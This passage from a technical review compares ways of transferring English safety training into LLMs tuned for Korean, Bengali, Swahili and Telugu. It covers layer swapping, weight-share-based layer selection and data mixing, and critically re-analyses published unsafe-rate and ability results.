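| 1–8 | Korean expert | θ_base + τ_L |
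| 9–28 | Safety expert | θ_base + τ_S |
| 29–32 | Korean expert | θ_base + τ_L |

This is task arithmetic in which each layer's changes from one expert are multiplied by 1 and those from the other by 0. The changes that remain keep their full size, but the merged model loses everything the Korean expert learned in 20 layers and everything the safety expert learned in the other 12. With one averaged layer at each border, layers 9 and 28 would be mixtures of the two experts, and 18 layers would come unchanged from the safety expert.

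The split doesn't cover the embedding and output layers. Bandarkar and colleagues found that averaging these layers worked better than taking them from the language expert, but this requires the two models' vocabularies to match.

Shin and Hwang used this 8-20-4 split as their fixed layer swap for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and it lowered the average unsafe rate of their language experts. The split takes more layers from the language expert than Bandarkar and colleagues recommended for maths, but it was one of the three that Bandarkar and Peng used. For Qwen3 8B, Shin and Hwang took four layers from the bottom and eight from the top, so a split that suits one model can't be assumed to suit another.

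### Reasons to expect safety in the middle layers

Bandarkar and colleagues explain their results with earlier research on models trained mostly on English. In these models, the first few layers seem to convert text in any language into an internal form close to English. The middle layers do most of the reasoning in that form, and the last few convert the result back. If this is right, a harmful Korean request would reach layer 9 in much the same form as its English translation. The safety expert's layers could then trigger the refusal they had learned in English, and the Korean expert's top layers would help put it into Korean. That last step might prevent the English refusals that the chat vector caused in Chinese models.

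The division is only approximate, since Bandarkar and colleagues also cite findings that language specialisation occurs throughout a model. The conversion may also fail in rarer languages, which would fit the finding that their safety neurons overlap less with those for English.

The best-known evidence about which layers carry safety comes from *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which compared each layer's outputs at the last position of a prompt in chat models. In the first layers, two harmless prompts were as similar to each other as a harmless prompt was to a harmful one, but in the middle layers a clear gap opened between the two kinds of pair. The pretrained versions that the researchers could check showed no such gap, so it seems to come from safety training. Freezing these middle layers during later fine-tuning preserved much more of the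 models' safety. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) found the same gap in other tests, and it was also absent from the lower layers.

To find the exact boundaries, Li, Yao and colleagues scaled the weights of different ranges of layers up or down and counted how often the model refused harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Baek's slides on the paper give the range as layers 6 to 12 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 6 to 14 for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which both have 32 layers.

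These ranges are a problem for the 8-20-4 split, because two or three of the seven safety layers in Llama 3 would come from the language expert, depending on whether layers are numbered from 0 or 1. With five bottom layers, the default for maths, all seven would come from the safety expert. This problem could not have shown up in the maths study, because maths training hardly changed the lower half of the model. Developers should therefore also try smaller bottom blocks, though rarer languages may need larger ones.

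The boundaries are uncertain. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, repeated the comparison with ten sets of harmful prompts and found the middle-layer gap every time. But they could not reproduce the counts of refused harmless questions, and the upper boundary changed with the question set. For Llama 3, refusals peaked when the scaled range ended at layer 13, 16 or 28, depending on the set. They kept the original lower boundary and did not search for another, so this method has not checked the boundary that matters most for the 8-20-4 split.

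They also tested three methods that look for safety in smaller parts of a model. One of these used ten prompt sets to pick out individual neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Of all the neurons it found with any set, 58% were found with every set. That share fell to 19% when they removed neurons that also mattered for ordinary instructions. Safety and general ability therefore seem to share many neurons, so swapping in the safety expert's middle layers may also discard changes that the language expert needs.

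Even a reliable gap between harmful and harmless prompts would show only where a model distinguishes them. Refusing is a further step, and later layers may contribute to it. The 2026 study also used mostly English prompts, so it gives little evidence about how models respond to requests in Swahili.

A developer can test a proposed split on the safety expert before merging, much as Bandarkar and colleagues tested their maths experts. The developer restores the base model's weights in the bottom eight and top four layers, then measures how much of the improvement in English refusals remains with only the 20 layers that the merge would keep. If most of the improvement disappears, the split is wrong for that expert. If it remains, the developer still has to check whether those 20 layers respond in the same way when their input is Korean text processed by the language expert's layers.

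## Choosing layers automatically to carry safety

A fixed split such as 8-20-4 divides every pair of experts at the same layers, even though training may have changed different layers in each expert. In January 2026, Shin and Hwang proposed choosing layers based on the weights instead. For each layer, their method calculates what share of each expert's total weight change occurred there. It takes the layer from the expert with the larger share, or averages the two versions if the shares are nearly equal. A second version chooses separately for the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer, so a merged layer may combine the Korean expert's attention part with the safety expert's feed-forward part.

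The calculation uses only the weights of the base model, the language expert and the safety expert, with no prompts. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* incorrectly describes it as an analysis of activations, the numbers a model produces while it processes text. That description does fit the search for safety neurons in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*. Without prompts, the method can show where an expert changed most, but not whether those changes affect refusals.

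### How the rule works

The module version has four steps:

1. **Measure the change.** For each module, divide the size of the expert's change by the size of the base model's weights in that module: r = ‖θ_expert − θ_base‖ / ‖θ_base‖.
2. **Turn the sizes into shares.** Divide each r by the sum of r over all modules of the same expert. The resulting shares, p, add up to 1 for each expert.
3. **Compare the experts.** Subtract the language expert's share from the safety expert's: d = p_S − p_L.
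4. **Choose.** If d is above 0.001, take the safety expert's module. If d is below −0.001, take the language expert's. Otherwise, average the two.

In the last step, the safety expert's share of the average, α, is 0.5. The layer version follows the same steps with whole layers.

Suppose a module has a share of 0.0180 in the safety expert and 0.0150 in the language expert. Then d = 0.0030, and the merged model gets the safety expert's module unchanged. If another module has shares of 0.0158 and 0.0152, d is only 0.0006, so the merged model gets the average of the two experts' modules, which keeps half of each expert's change.

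The threshold of 0.001 is small compared with a module's average share. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and therefore 64 modules, so the average share is 1/64, or about 0.0156. Qwen3 8B has 36 layers according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), so its average is 1/72, or about 0.0139. Shin and Hwang describe a module beyond the threshold as having a strong preference for one expert, but a gap of about 7% of the average share is enough to cross it. Whole layers have shares about twice as large, so the same threshold is a smaller fraction of their average share and leaves less room for averaging.

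Each expert's shares add up to 1, so the values of d over all modules add up to zero. If the safety expert has the larger share in some modules, the language expert must have the larger share in others, by the same total amount. The rule can therefore never choose the safety expert for every module, however little the language expert has learned.

### What the shares leave out

Turning sizes into shares removes information about how much each expert changed overall. Suppose the safety expert's relative changes add up to 0.01 over all modules and the language expert's add up to 0.1. In the first module of the example, the safety expert's change would be 0.00018 of the base weights and the language expert's 0.0015. The language expert changed this module about eight times as much, yet the rule discards its version because the module accounts for only 1.5% of the language expert's total change,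 compared with 1.8% of the safety expert's.

This could easily happen, because Shin and Hwang trained their experts very differently. The safety expert had a learning rate of 0.00001, while the language experts' rates on Llama ranged from 0.0000006 for Swahili to 0.000006 for Korean. The safety expert therefore took larger steps, but probably far fewer of them. At 16 examples per step, one pass through its 2,000 examples takes 125 steps, compared with 4,375 to 5,000 for a language expert. We can't tell from these settings alone whose weights changed more, and the paper's charts show only normalised values.

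Normalising guarantees that both experts contribute. If the rule compared absolute sizes instead of shares, it could select nearly every module from the more heavily trained expert, much as TIES resolves every conflict in favour of the larger change when there are only two models. However, normalising also makes the rule treat a barely changed expert and a heavily changed one alike.

The case for choosing by module comes from Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Submodule Linearity Enhances Task Arithmetic Performance in LLMs*, who tested whether adding part of a task vector produces a proportional part of its effect:

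f(x; θ_base + ατ) ≈ f(x; θ_base) + α[f(x; θ_base + τ) − f(x; θ_base)]

Here f(x; θ) is the output for input x with weights θ. With α = 0.5, for example, half the weight change should produce half the output change. In versions of Llama 2 tuned for maths, programming and translation, this was far from true of whole models but nearly true of individual layers, attention modules and feed-forward modules.

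That finding supports averaging within a module more than picking one. Dai and colleagues also fed each module the same input before and after changing its weights, whereas a module in a swapped model receives input from parts of another expert. They set their merging weights by running 30 examples per task through the models and calculating which weights best reproduced each expert's outputs, rather than by using the size of the changes.

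### Size and direction

The rule assumes that the modules an expert changed most are the ones it needs most. Bandarkar and colleagues had already found a maths expert that did not need its most heavily changed layer. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *SafeMERGE*. They also repaired models layer by layer, but chose the layers by the direction of the changes.

They tuned chat models on English tasks with LoRA and trained a separate safety model on examples from the same public collection that Shin and Hwang used. For each layer, they measured how closely the tuned model's change, ΔW, lined up with the chat vector, V:

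ρ = cos(ΔW, CΔW), where C = VVᵀ/‖V‖

CΔW is the tuning change projected onto the directions in V, and ρ is close to 1 when the projection hardly alters it. If ρ fell below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, they blended the layer with the safety model's version. For comparison, they also chose layers by Euclidean distance, which measures only size. The table shows the results for two models tuned on school mathematics:

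| Model | How layers were chosen | Mathematics score | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No repair | 78.2 | 28.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | By distance | 42.1 | 17.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | By direction | 78.5 | 8.8% |
| Qwen-2-7B | No repair | 70.1 | 25.3% |
| Qwen-2-7B | By distance | 45.3 | 15.8% |
| Qwen-2-7B | By direction | 72.9 | 8.2% |

Choosing by distance did worse on both measures, and Llama lost nearly half its mathematics score. Djuhera and colleagues explain that a large change may be a useful part of the new skill, so its size does not show that it harmed safety. This is only indirect evidence against Shin and Hwang's rule, which compares shares between two experts and uses fully separate language and safety training. But it is a good reason to also try a rule based on direction, which Shin and Hwang did not include in their comparison.

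### The experiment

Shin and Hwang used two chat models as bases, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, and trained language experts in Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu on 70,000 to 80,000 examples each. The data came from public collections such as Aya, translated instruction sets and, for three of the languages, translation pairs. They trained the safety expert on 2,000 English safety examples.

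None of the four languages is among the eight that Llama 3 officially supports. Meta warns in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that it did not tune the models for safety in other languages. The original Llama therefore already had a high unsafe rate in all four, so a successful merge would have to do more than undo the damage from language tuning.

Shin and Hwang tested safety with MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, assembled it from 15 prompts in OpenAI's GPT-4 report and 300 from an Anthropic collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers. Native speakers translated it into nine languages, including Korean, Bengali and Swahili, but not Telugu. Shin and Hwang had GPT-4o translate the prompts into Telugu, and also used it for Korean although a human translation already existed.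 They describe all four languages as low-resource, while Deng and colleagues class Korean as medium-resource. Each prompt accounts for about 0.3 percentage points of the result, so small differences between methods mean little.

Two judge models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3Guard, labelled the answers. The unsafe rates based on their labels differ widely in Swahili, where both judges also agreed least with human labels. The comparison covered task arithmetic, TIES, DARE, the fixed swap and a model trained on mixed data.

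### Unsafe rates on Llama and Qwen

The table gives the unsafe rates on Llama according to Gemma:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Korean | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 37.8% | 42.8% | 55.9% | 47.4% | 46.0% |
| Language experts | 57.9% | 50.0% | 58.5% | 49.3% | 53.9% |
| Safety expert | 11.8% | 20.0% | 33.4% | 31.5% | 24.2% |
| Task arithmetic | 22.5% | 34.0% | 44.8% | 38.1% | 34.9% |
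| TIES | 42.5% | 28.6% | 39.7% | 31.1% | 35.5% |
| DARE | 29.2% | 34.6% | 50.8% | 37.5% | 38.0% |
| Fixed swap | 23.6% | 27.3% | 40.8% | 34.2% | 31.5% |
| Automatic choice by layer | 12.8% | 31.2% | 48.8% | 32.6% | 31.4% |
| Automatic choice by module | 15.8% | 32.0% | 44.3% | 33.5% | 31.4% |

Every merging method made the language experts safer on average, and choosing layers automatically cut their mean unsafe rate from 53.9% to 31.4%. The rate fell most in Korean, from 57.9% to 12.8%, which is close to the safety expert's rate and far below the original chat model's. In Swahili it fell only from 58.5% to 48.8%.

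On Llama, every merging method was less safe on average than the safety expert alone, although Shin and Hwang write that merged models were generally as safe or safer. The safety expert, which was trained only on English safety examples, had a mean unsafe rate of 24.2%, about 7 points below the best merges. Combining it with a language expert is therefore worthwhile only if the language expert adds something in return for the lost safety.

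TIES had the worst rate of any merge in Korean but the lowest mean in the other three languages, 33.1% compared with 34.1% for the fixed swap and 37.5% for automatic choice by layer. Learning rates may explain this. The Korean expert's learning rate was six times that of the Bengali and Telugu experts and ten times that of the Swahili expert, so its changes were probably larger and would have overridden the safety expert's changes more often where the two conflicted. The share-based rule avoids this problem, and it did best in Korean.

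On Qwen, there was less safety to transfer:

| Qwen3 8B | Korean | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 10.7% | 32.0% | 72.9% | 50.0% | 41.4% |
| Language experts | 44.6% | 36.8% | 73.4% | 52.8% | 51.9% |
| Safety expert | 6.6% | 31.5% | 75.8% | 51.2% | 41.3% |
| Task arithmetic | 14.0% | 33.0% | 77.5% | 45.4% | 42.5% |
| TIES | 18.4% | 36.2% | 74.9% | 51.1% | 45.2% |
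| DARE | 15.9% | 33.7% | 76.2% | 49.2% | 43.8% |
| Fixed swap | 7.1% | 31.0% | 74.8% | 47.1% | 40.0% |
| Automatic choice by layer | 6.4% | 26.3% | 74.3% | 45.5% | 38.1% |
| Automatic choice by module | 6.6% | 29.7% | 73.0% | 48.4% | 39.4% |

Safety training lowered Qwen's unsafe rate in English from 21.9% to 1.9%, but across the other four languages the safety expert was hardly safer than the original model. Swapping layers lowered the language experts' unsafe rate across those four languages from 51.9% to 38.1%. Most of that drop came from Korean, where tuning had raised the rate from 10.7% to 44.6% and swapping brought it down to 6.4%. In Swahili the rate did not improve, going from 73.4% to 74.3%. The most encouraging result was in Bengali, where the merged model's rate of 26.3% was lower than that of the original model or either expert. When measured with Qwen3Guard, however, the merged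 model's Bengali rate was 15.7%, slightly above the safety expert's 14.4%.

Choosing by module did not improve safety further. Its mean was the same as for choosing by layer on Llama and slightly worse on Qwen. Under Qwen3Guard, choosing by layer also had the lower mean on both models. The better linearity of single modules therefore did not lead to safer merges here.

### Automatic choice against a fixed split

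According to Shin and Hwang, automatic choice by layer beat the fixed swap in 14 of 20 comparisons, tied in one and lost in five. Four of the 20 are averages of the others, and without them it won 11 of 16. Those 16 cover only eight combinations of model and language, because two judges rated each set of answers. Both judges found automatic choice safer in four combinations and the fixed swap safer in one, Bengali on Llama. They disagreed on the other three.

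Some of the wins are also tiny. Gemma's rates for Qwen in Swahili, 74.3% and 74.8%, differ by one or two prompts. For module choice, the paper reports 13 wins out of 20, or 10 out of 16 without the averages.

On Llama, the advantage of automatic choice by layer over the fixed swap comes almost entirely from Korean. With Gemma as the judge, automatic choice had an unsafe rate 10.8 points lower in Korean and 1.6 lower in Telugu, but 3.9 higher in Bengali and 8.0 higher in Swahili. The means were therefore nearly equal, at 31.4% for automatic choice and 31.5% for the fixed swap. With Qwen3Guard as the judge, the means were 18.7% and 21.2%, but they would be almost identical without Korean. On Qwen, automatic choice was safer in all four languages when judged by Gemma, but showed no difference on average when judged by Qwen3Guard.

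The fixed swap might have done better with another split. Shin and Hwang tried nine on Llama in Bengali, with these unsafe rates according to Gemma:

| Bottom layers from the language expert | 2 top layers | 4 top layers | 6 top layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 23.8% | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| 8 | 30.8% | 27.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 37.1% | 34.3% | 36.2% |

Increasing the number of bottom layers from six to ten raises the mean over the three columns from 25.5% to 35.9%. The number of top layers makes hardly any difference, even though going from two to six also takes four layers away from the safety expert, so the position of the lost layers must matter more than their number. Qwen3Guard's rates follow the same pattern, rising from 19.3% to 28.3% with the additional bottom layers. Layers 7 to 10, which go to the language expert in the bottom row but not in the top row, also lie within the range that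 the safety-layers study identified for the earlier Llama 3.

All three splits with six bottom layers were safer in Bengali than either automatic method, which had unsafe rates of 31.2% when choosing by layer and 32.0% when choosing by module. The 6-22-4 split had an unsafe rate of 26.4% and averaged 44.1 on three ability tests, compared with 44.8 for choosing by module. The effect of the bottom block is too consistent to be luck, although picking the best of nine splits on the test itself exaggerates that split's advantage.

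Shin and Hwang conclude from these trials that hand-picked boundaries do not generalise reliably. A developer would not have known in advance to choose six bottom layers over eight. But the automatic rule did not find a comparably safe combination either, and their charts suggest a possible reason. In Bengali, the language expert's attention changes were relatively strong in the lower and upper layers, while the safety expert's were more even across layers. The rule therefore tends to give the lower attention parts to the language expert, although the trials suggest that some lower layers matter for refusals. In the feed-forward parts, the language expert's shares were larger in the upper layers.

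### What the merged models refused

Shin and Hwang also report how the module version on Llama compares with the original chat model in 18 categories of harm. No category got worse in Korean, Bengali or Telugu. In Swahili, five got worse, including misinformation and weapons, and six did not change. Some of the other changes look large because the categories contain few prompts. For example, the 62.5-point improvement for self-harm in Telugu probably amounts to five prompts out of eight.

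The paper prints one answer per language from the merged model, and all four are in the user's language. This is encouraging, because the chat vector made some Chinese models refuse in English. In the Korean example, the original Llama explained how to hide a corpse, while the merged model said it could not give legal advice and recommended an expert. In the Swahili example, which asked how to ruin a colleague's reputation, the merged model seems to have tried to decline but left out the negation, so its sentence reads literally as an offer of information on ways to harm people. It then discussed working respectfully. This is a poor refusal, though it may count as safe because it contains no instructions.

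### How much language ability there was to keep

Shin and Hwang also claim that the method preserves what the language experts learned. They tested this on MMMLU (a multilingual version of the MMLU exam), the reading test Belebele and the MGSM mathematics problems. They report that the merged models did about as well as the language experts, and up to 4% better on MGSM in Korean and Bengali.

But the language experts scored below the original chat models on MMMLU and MGSM. By these two measures, tuning on 70,000 to 80,000 examples had added no ability for the merge to preserve. Where a merged model beat the language expert at mathematics, swapping may only have restored ability that tuning had removed. On Belebele, a misprint overstates the gain over the original Llama. The paper gives that model's average as 50.1, but its scores in the four languages average 55.1. A merged model that scored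 56 would therefore be about 1 point better than the original, not 6.

The tests could still miss real gains, such as better writing in Telugu, because all three require short answers that are either right or wrong. But a developer can only test whether swapping preserves such gains by using an expert that has been shown to have them. With these experts, using the safety expert alone would have been a serious alternative on Llama, although Shin and Hwang report that it did worse on general ability in some languages.

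Automatic choice by layer won 11 of 22 ability comparisons against the fixed swap, tied one and lost 10, so neither was clearly better. Choice by module did somewhat better, with 13 wins, two ties and seven losses. The paper reports this as 68%, which is correct only if ties count as wins. The wins alone are 59%.

MMMLU is also nearly useless for detecting damage in Bengali, because the merged models scored between 23% and 28%, close to guessing, at every setting the paper reports for that language. None of the tests measures over-refusal.

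### How the settings were chosen

The method has two settings, the threshold and the averaging weight α, and Shin and Hwang chose both by comparing scores on the same benchmarks they used for the final results. Their table for α is for Bengali, with the module version and unsafe rates from Qwen3Guard:

| α, share of the safety expert in averaged modules | Unsafe rate, Llama | Unsafe rate, Qwen | MGSM, Llama | MGSM, Qwen |
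|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 24.8% | 16.8% | 48.0 | 62.8 |
| 0.5 | 22.3% | 14.6% | 47.6 | 63.2 |
| 0.7 | 21.0% | 19.1% | 47.6 | 61.2 |

Equal averaging is a reasonable compromise here. Giving the safety expert a larger share made Llama slightly safer, by about four prompts, but made Qwen less safe, by about 14 prompts. The best value of α therefore differs between the two models even within one language. The Bengali results in the main comparison are no longer an independent test of α, but the results for the other three languages are.

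For the threshold, they compared 0.001 with 0, which would switch off averaging. They write that 0.001 did better on every benchmark, but in their table it did better in nine of twelve comparisons, worse in two and the same in one. The differences were usually less than a point. They label this table as Bengali too, but the module version on Llama scores 36.2 on MMMLU here and 28.0 in the table for α, with the same settings, so the threshold table probably contains averages over several languages.

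The threshold that decides which modules carry over from the safety expert was chosen using only exam and mathematics scores, with no safety scores. A developer who applies the method to new experts could try several thresholds with little extra work and compare them on harmful prompts that are not used in the final test. These trials should also include a few fixed splits with small bottom blocks.

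## Merging compared with training on mixed data

A developer with safety examples can add them to the language expert's training data instead of training a separate safety expert, so that one run teaches both Korean and refusals. Data mixing is the usual way to teach a model several skills, so merging is worthwhile only if it gives better results or costs less.

Both methods require the developer to decide how much to emphasize safety. When training on mixed data, the developer sets the share of safety examples and has to train again to try a different share. Merging lets the developer change the weight on the safety expert without any training.

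### Eight merges against a 15% mixture

Aakanksha and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They started from an earlier checkpoint of Aya 23 8B, a multilingual Cohere model not optimised for safety, and worked in English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Arabic and Russian. For general data, they translated 10,000 English prompts into the other languages. For safety data, they took harmful prompts written by people and generated many similar ones, each with a safe answer.

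One experiment compared a model trained on a mixture with about 15% safety data to a merge of two models, one trained only on general data and the other only on safety data. The comparison was done with SFT and again with DPO, using four merging methods each time.

The safety data covered all six languages, so the study tests how best to use safety data that a developer already has. It does not test whether English refusals carry over to a language without safety data, which most of the merges described so far were meant to achieve.

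GPT-4 judged the answers to harmful prompts in all six languages. It also compared each model's answers to ordinary prompts with those of the starting model, which gives a win rate. The table shows the change in harmful answers from the starting model, and the win rates:

| Model | Harmful answers, SFT | Win rate, SFT | Harmful answers, DPO | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General data only | −41.4% | 70.0% | −39.2% | 70.7% |
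| 15% safety mixture | −56.6% | 67.4% | −54.7% | 71.0% |
| Safety data only | −64.4% | 64.8% | −68.2% | 75.0% |
| Linear merge (weighted average) | −49.1% | 76.0% | −48.6% | 75.0% |
| SLERP | −58.2% | 72.6% | −57.8% | 78.0% |
| TIES | −45.2% | 74.9% | −65.1% | 63.6% |
| DARE-TIES | −56.1% | 70.0% | −55.9% | 78.5% |

Merging improved on mixing by up to 10% in safety and 8% in general performance, according to the abstract. These two figures come from different merges, and each merge did worse than the mixture on the other measure. TIES with DPO cut harmful answers by 10.4 points more than the mixture did, but its win rate was 7.4 points lower. The linear merge with SFT had a win rate 8.6 points higher than the mixture's, but it reduced harmful answers by 7.5 points less.

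Aakanksha and colleagues conclude that merging generally balances safety and general performance better than mixing. Four of the eight merges were safer than the mixture and seven gave better general answers, but only three did both: SLERP with either kind of training, and DARE-TIES with DPO. These three were only 1 to 3 points safer than the mixture. For every 100 harmful answers from the starting model, the DPO mixture gave about 45 and the SLERP merge about 42.

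The kind of training mattered as much as the merging method. The paper's claim that almost all merges were safer than the model trained on mixed data holds only for DPO. With SFT, three of the four merges were less safe than that model, and TIES, the safest merge with DPO, was the least safe. Some languages had larger losses than these averages show.

### Giving the mixture more than one try

The merges had an advantage in this comparison because Aakanksha and colleagues tried five values between 0 and 1 for how much each model should contribute, but only one ratio for the data mixture. They chose that ratio, 15%, because it resembles common practice, rather than searching for the best one.

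The safety-only runs suggest that a larger share of safety data would have helped. Within each kind of training, they reduced harm more than any merge did. With DPO, the safety-only model also had a win rate of 75.0%, at least as high as the linear and TIES merges. SLERP and DARE-TIES had slightly higher win rates but gave at least a third more harmful answers. A mixture with 30% or 50% safety data might have matched those two merges, but the comparison includes no mixture between 15% and 100%.

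Merging's advantage in general quality is more convincing, at least with SFT. None of the three models trained without merging had a win rate above 70.0%, and every merge reached at least that. A different data mixture would probably not have closed the gap.

Mixing did better in a later study by Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), a different team whose paper is also called *Mix Data or Merge Models?* but has a different subtitle. The study compared thirteen merging methods with three data mixtures, using DPO and English data. The best mixture left out examples that pulled the model in conflicting directions. On a combined score for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it beat nine of the thirteen merges on Llama 3 and nine on Mistral. The merges that beat it were mostly newer methods, including the team's own.

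On Llama 3, all three mixtures scored higher than twelve of the thirteen merges on harmful prompts alone. The best merges were slightly less safe but made up for this by refusing fewer harmless requests on OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal.

Morrison, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Merge to Learn*, found a similar trade-off in a fairer comparison. They used an English assistant based on Llama 2 7B, along with 275,000 general examples and 66,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. They compared retraining the assistant with five amounts of safety data against merging in a separately trained safety vector at five strengths. The best versions from the two approaches were about equally safe and kept nearly all of the assistant's general ability.

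The two approaches differed more in over-refusal. When Morrison and colleagues added science, coding and safety together, the retrained model scored 37.2 out of 100 for answering harmless prompts that sound dangerous, while the merged model scored 93.2. However, the merged model was less safe, scoring 84.0 compared with the retrained model's 95.0. Every safety example was a harmful prompt followed by a refusal, which may have taught the retrained model to refuse anything that sounded similar. Adding harmless prompts that sound dangerous to the training data might have reduced this.

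Neither Aakanksha and colleagues nor Shin and Hwang measured over-refusal. If these English results hold in other languages, both teams may have missed one of merging's main benefits.

### Safety weight and the order of training

Aakanksha and colleagues also varied the safety model's weight in the linear merge. Increasing it made the merged model safer but its general answers worse. They report that a weight of 0.3 was enough to make the merged model safer than the model trained on mixed data, and that its general answers were better than that model's at every weight.

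This is hard to reconcile with the main results, in which the linear merge scored lower than the mixture on safety, by 7.5 points with SFT and 6.1 with DPO. The search behind those results included weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so it should have found a linear merge that beat the mixture on both measures. Perhaps the weight was chosen for general quality, since the linear merge had the highest win rate of all the SFT models. If the sweep is right, linear merging is a stronger method than the main results suggest, and a developer should use a safety test to choose the weight.

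Another experiment compared the order of merging and DPO, using SLERP:

| Order of steps | Harmful answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, then merge | −58.2% | 72.6% |
| SFT, DPO, then merge | −57.8% | 78.0% |
| SFT, merge, then DPO | −61.2% | 74.0% |

Running DPO after the merge gave the safest model, while running it before gave the best general answers. The paper recommends merging first, which makes sense if safety is the priority. Merging first also takes one DPO run instead of two, but a developer who later changes the merge has to repeat that run.

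The chat vector worked best in the opposite order, with training first and the merge last. The two results may be compatible, because SFT on ordinary instructions can weaken the refusals a merge has added, while DPO can strengthen them if its answer pairs include harmful prompts.

### Merging models trained in different languages

The experiments described so far merged a safety model with a general model. Aakanksha and colleagues also trained a separate model for each of the six languages, using 15% safety data for each, and merged them with TIES. Compared with a single model trained on all six languages together, the merged model reduced harm by up to 6.6 points more and had a win rate up to 3.8 points higher.

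TIES had been the least safe method for combining a safety model with a general one after SFT. It probably did better when merging across languages because every model had already learned both safety and general tasks, so the merge did not have to balance two opposing sets of changes. This suggests mixing safety data into each language's training and then merging the resulting models, which requires safety data in every language.

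Merging models for three languages worked better than merging models for six, by about 2 points on safety and 6 on general quality. Aakanksha and colleagues take this as a sign that the languages interfere with each other. But they chose English, French and Spanish as the three because these languages are closely related, so the choice of languages may matter as much as their number.

*Building Multilingual Bridges* (Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues, 2026), a newer study from Cohere's research lab, found that mixing worked better for a different behaviour, writing out reasoning in the user's language. The study used a model with 3.35 billion weights. Merging specialist models for different languages produced a model that solved problems well but reasoned entirely in English. Training an English reasoning model further on the other languages produced one that reasoned in the right language but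 solved fewer problems. Mixing all the data from the start gave the best balance between problem-solving and reasoning in the user's language.

Mofakhami and colleagues explain that averaging specialist models cancels what each has learned about replying in the language of the prompt. Refusals might also come out in the wrong language, as they did when the chat vector made Chinese models refuse in English. The safety score in the six-language study would not reveal this because it counts only harmful answers.

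The same team also found that the results of mixing can depend heavily on the proportions. In languages for which the model had seen no reasoning examples, it reasoned in the user's language on 46% of mathematics problems when the mixture contained no ordinary multilingual instructions, and on 89% when they made up 10% of it. At around 40%, the model started to skip its reasoning. Testing a single ratio can therefore badly underestimate how well mixing can work.

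### English safety data in a language expert

Shin and Hwang provide the comparison closest to the usual problem, where the safety data are only in English. Besides their merges, they trained models on language data and English safety examples together. The table gives the unsafe rate of each mixed model, followed by that of the model made by automatic layer choice:

| Model and judge | Korean | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu | Mean |
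|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, judged by Gemma | 37.1% / 12.8% | 32.7% / 31.2% | 42.6% / 48.8% | 42.2% / 32.6% | 38.7% / 31.4% |
| Llama, judged by Qwen3Guard | 35.9% / 11.8% | 22.2% / 24.8% | 12.7% / 13.6% | 33.3% / 24.5% | 26.0% / 18.7% |
| Qwen, judged by Gemma | 11.4% / 6.4% | 34.0% / 26.3% | 73.0% / 74.3% | 52.1% / 45.5% | 42.7% / 38.1% |
| Qwen, judged by Qwen3Guard | 12.1% / 6.8% | 23.2% / 15.7% | 29.2% / 29.9% | 38.7% / 33.7% | 25.8% / 21.5% |

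Swapping was safer on average in all four rows. On Llama, though, most of the difference comes from Korean, and without it the means from Gemma's scores are 39.2% for mixing and 37.5% for swapping. In Swahili, the mixed model was slightly safer in every row. On Qwen, based on Gemma's scores, mixing did about as well as task arithmetic and better than TIES or DARE.

Swapping also did better on the ability tests, but usually by a point or less. The biggest difference was in mathematics on Llama, where the mixed models averaged 46.6 and the swapped ones 50.2. The language experts, trained without safety data, averaged 48.8.

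This was a weak version of mixing. It combined about 2,000 safety examples with 70,000 to 80,000 examples in the target language, so safety made up less than 3% of the training data, compared with about 15% in the study by Aakanksha and colleagues. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) combines 20,000 safety examples with 60,000 multilingual instructions. Its safety examples include harmless requests that a model should answer. Its control model gets 20,000 more ordinary instructions in place of the safety examples, so that both models train on the same amount of data.

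The learning rate may have put mixing at a further disadvantage. On Llama, Shin and Hwang trained the safety expert at about 17 times the learning rate of the Swahili expert. If they trained the mixed Swahili model at the Swahili expert's rate, each safety example would have changed its weights much less than it changed the safety expert's.

The results show that swapping can make better use of 2,000 English safety examples than simply adding them to a large language dataset, but not that it beats a well-tuned mixture. Repeating the safety examples several times in the mixture would be an easy next test that needs no new data.

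### What each approach costs

Merging saves hardly any computing for a first version, because adding Shin and Hwang's safety examples to every language's training run would lengthen training by less than 3%.

The savings come later, when something changes. Suppose a developer keeps a separate model for each of four languages:

| Task | Data mixing | Merging |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 4 language runs, each with safety data | 4 language runs and 1 safety run |
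| Add a fifth language | 1 language run with safety data | 1 language run |
| Use new safety data | Repeat every language run | 1 safety run |
| Change the weight on safety | Repeat every language run | No training |

With Shin and Hwang's datasets, retraining all four models on new safety data would take about 18,000 to 20,500 steps, while training a new safety expert would take 125. The developer could also give each finished language expert some extra safety training, which would take almost as little compute as merging. But when Morrison and colleagues tried this in English, the model's general scores fell by 40%, while merging left them almost unchanged.

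The reduction in training steps they report also depends heavily on the number of retraining attempts. They counted 517 steps for merging and 12,311 for retraining, a ratio of about 1 to 24, but the second figure covers five complete retrainings. One retraining with all the safety data would take about 2,670 steps, roughly five times as many as merging.

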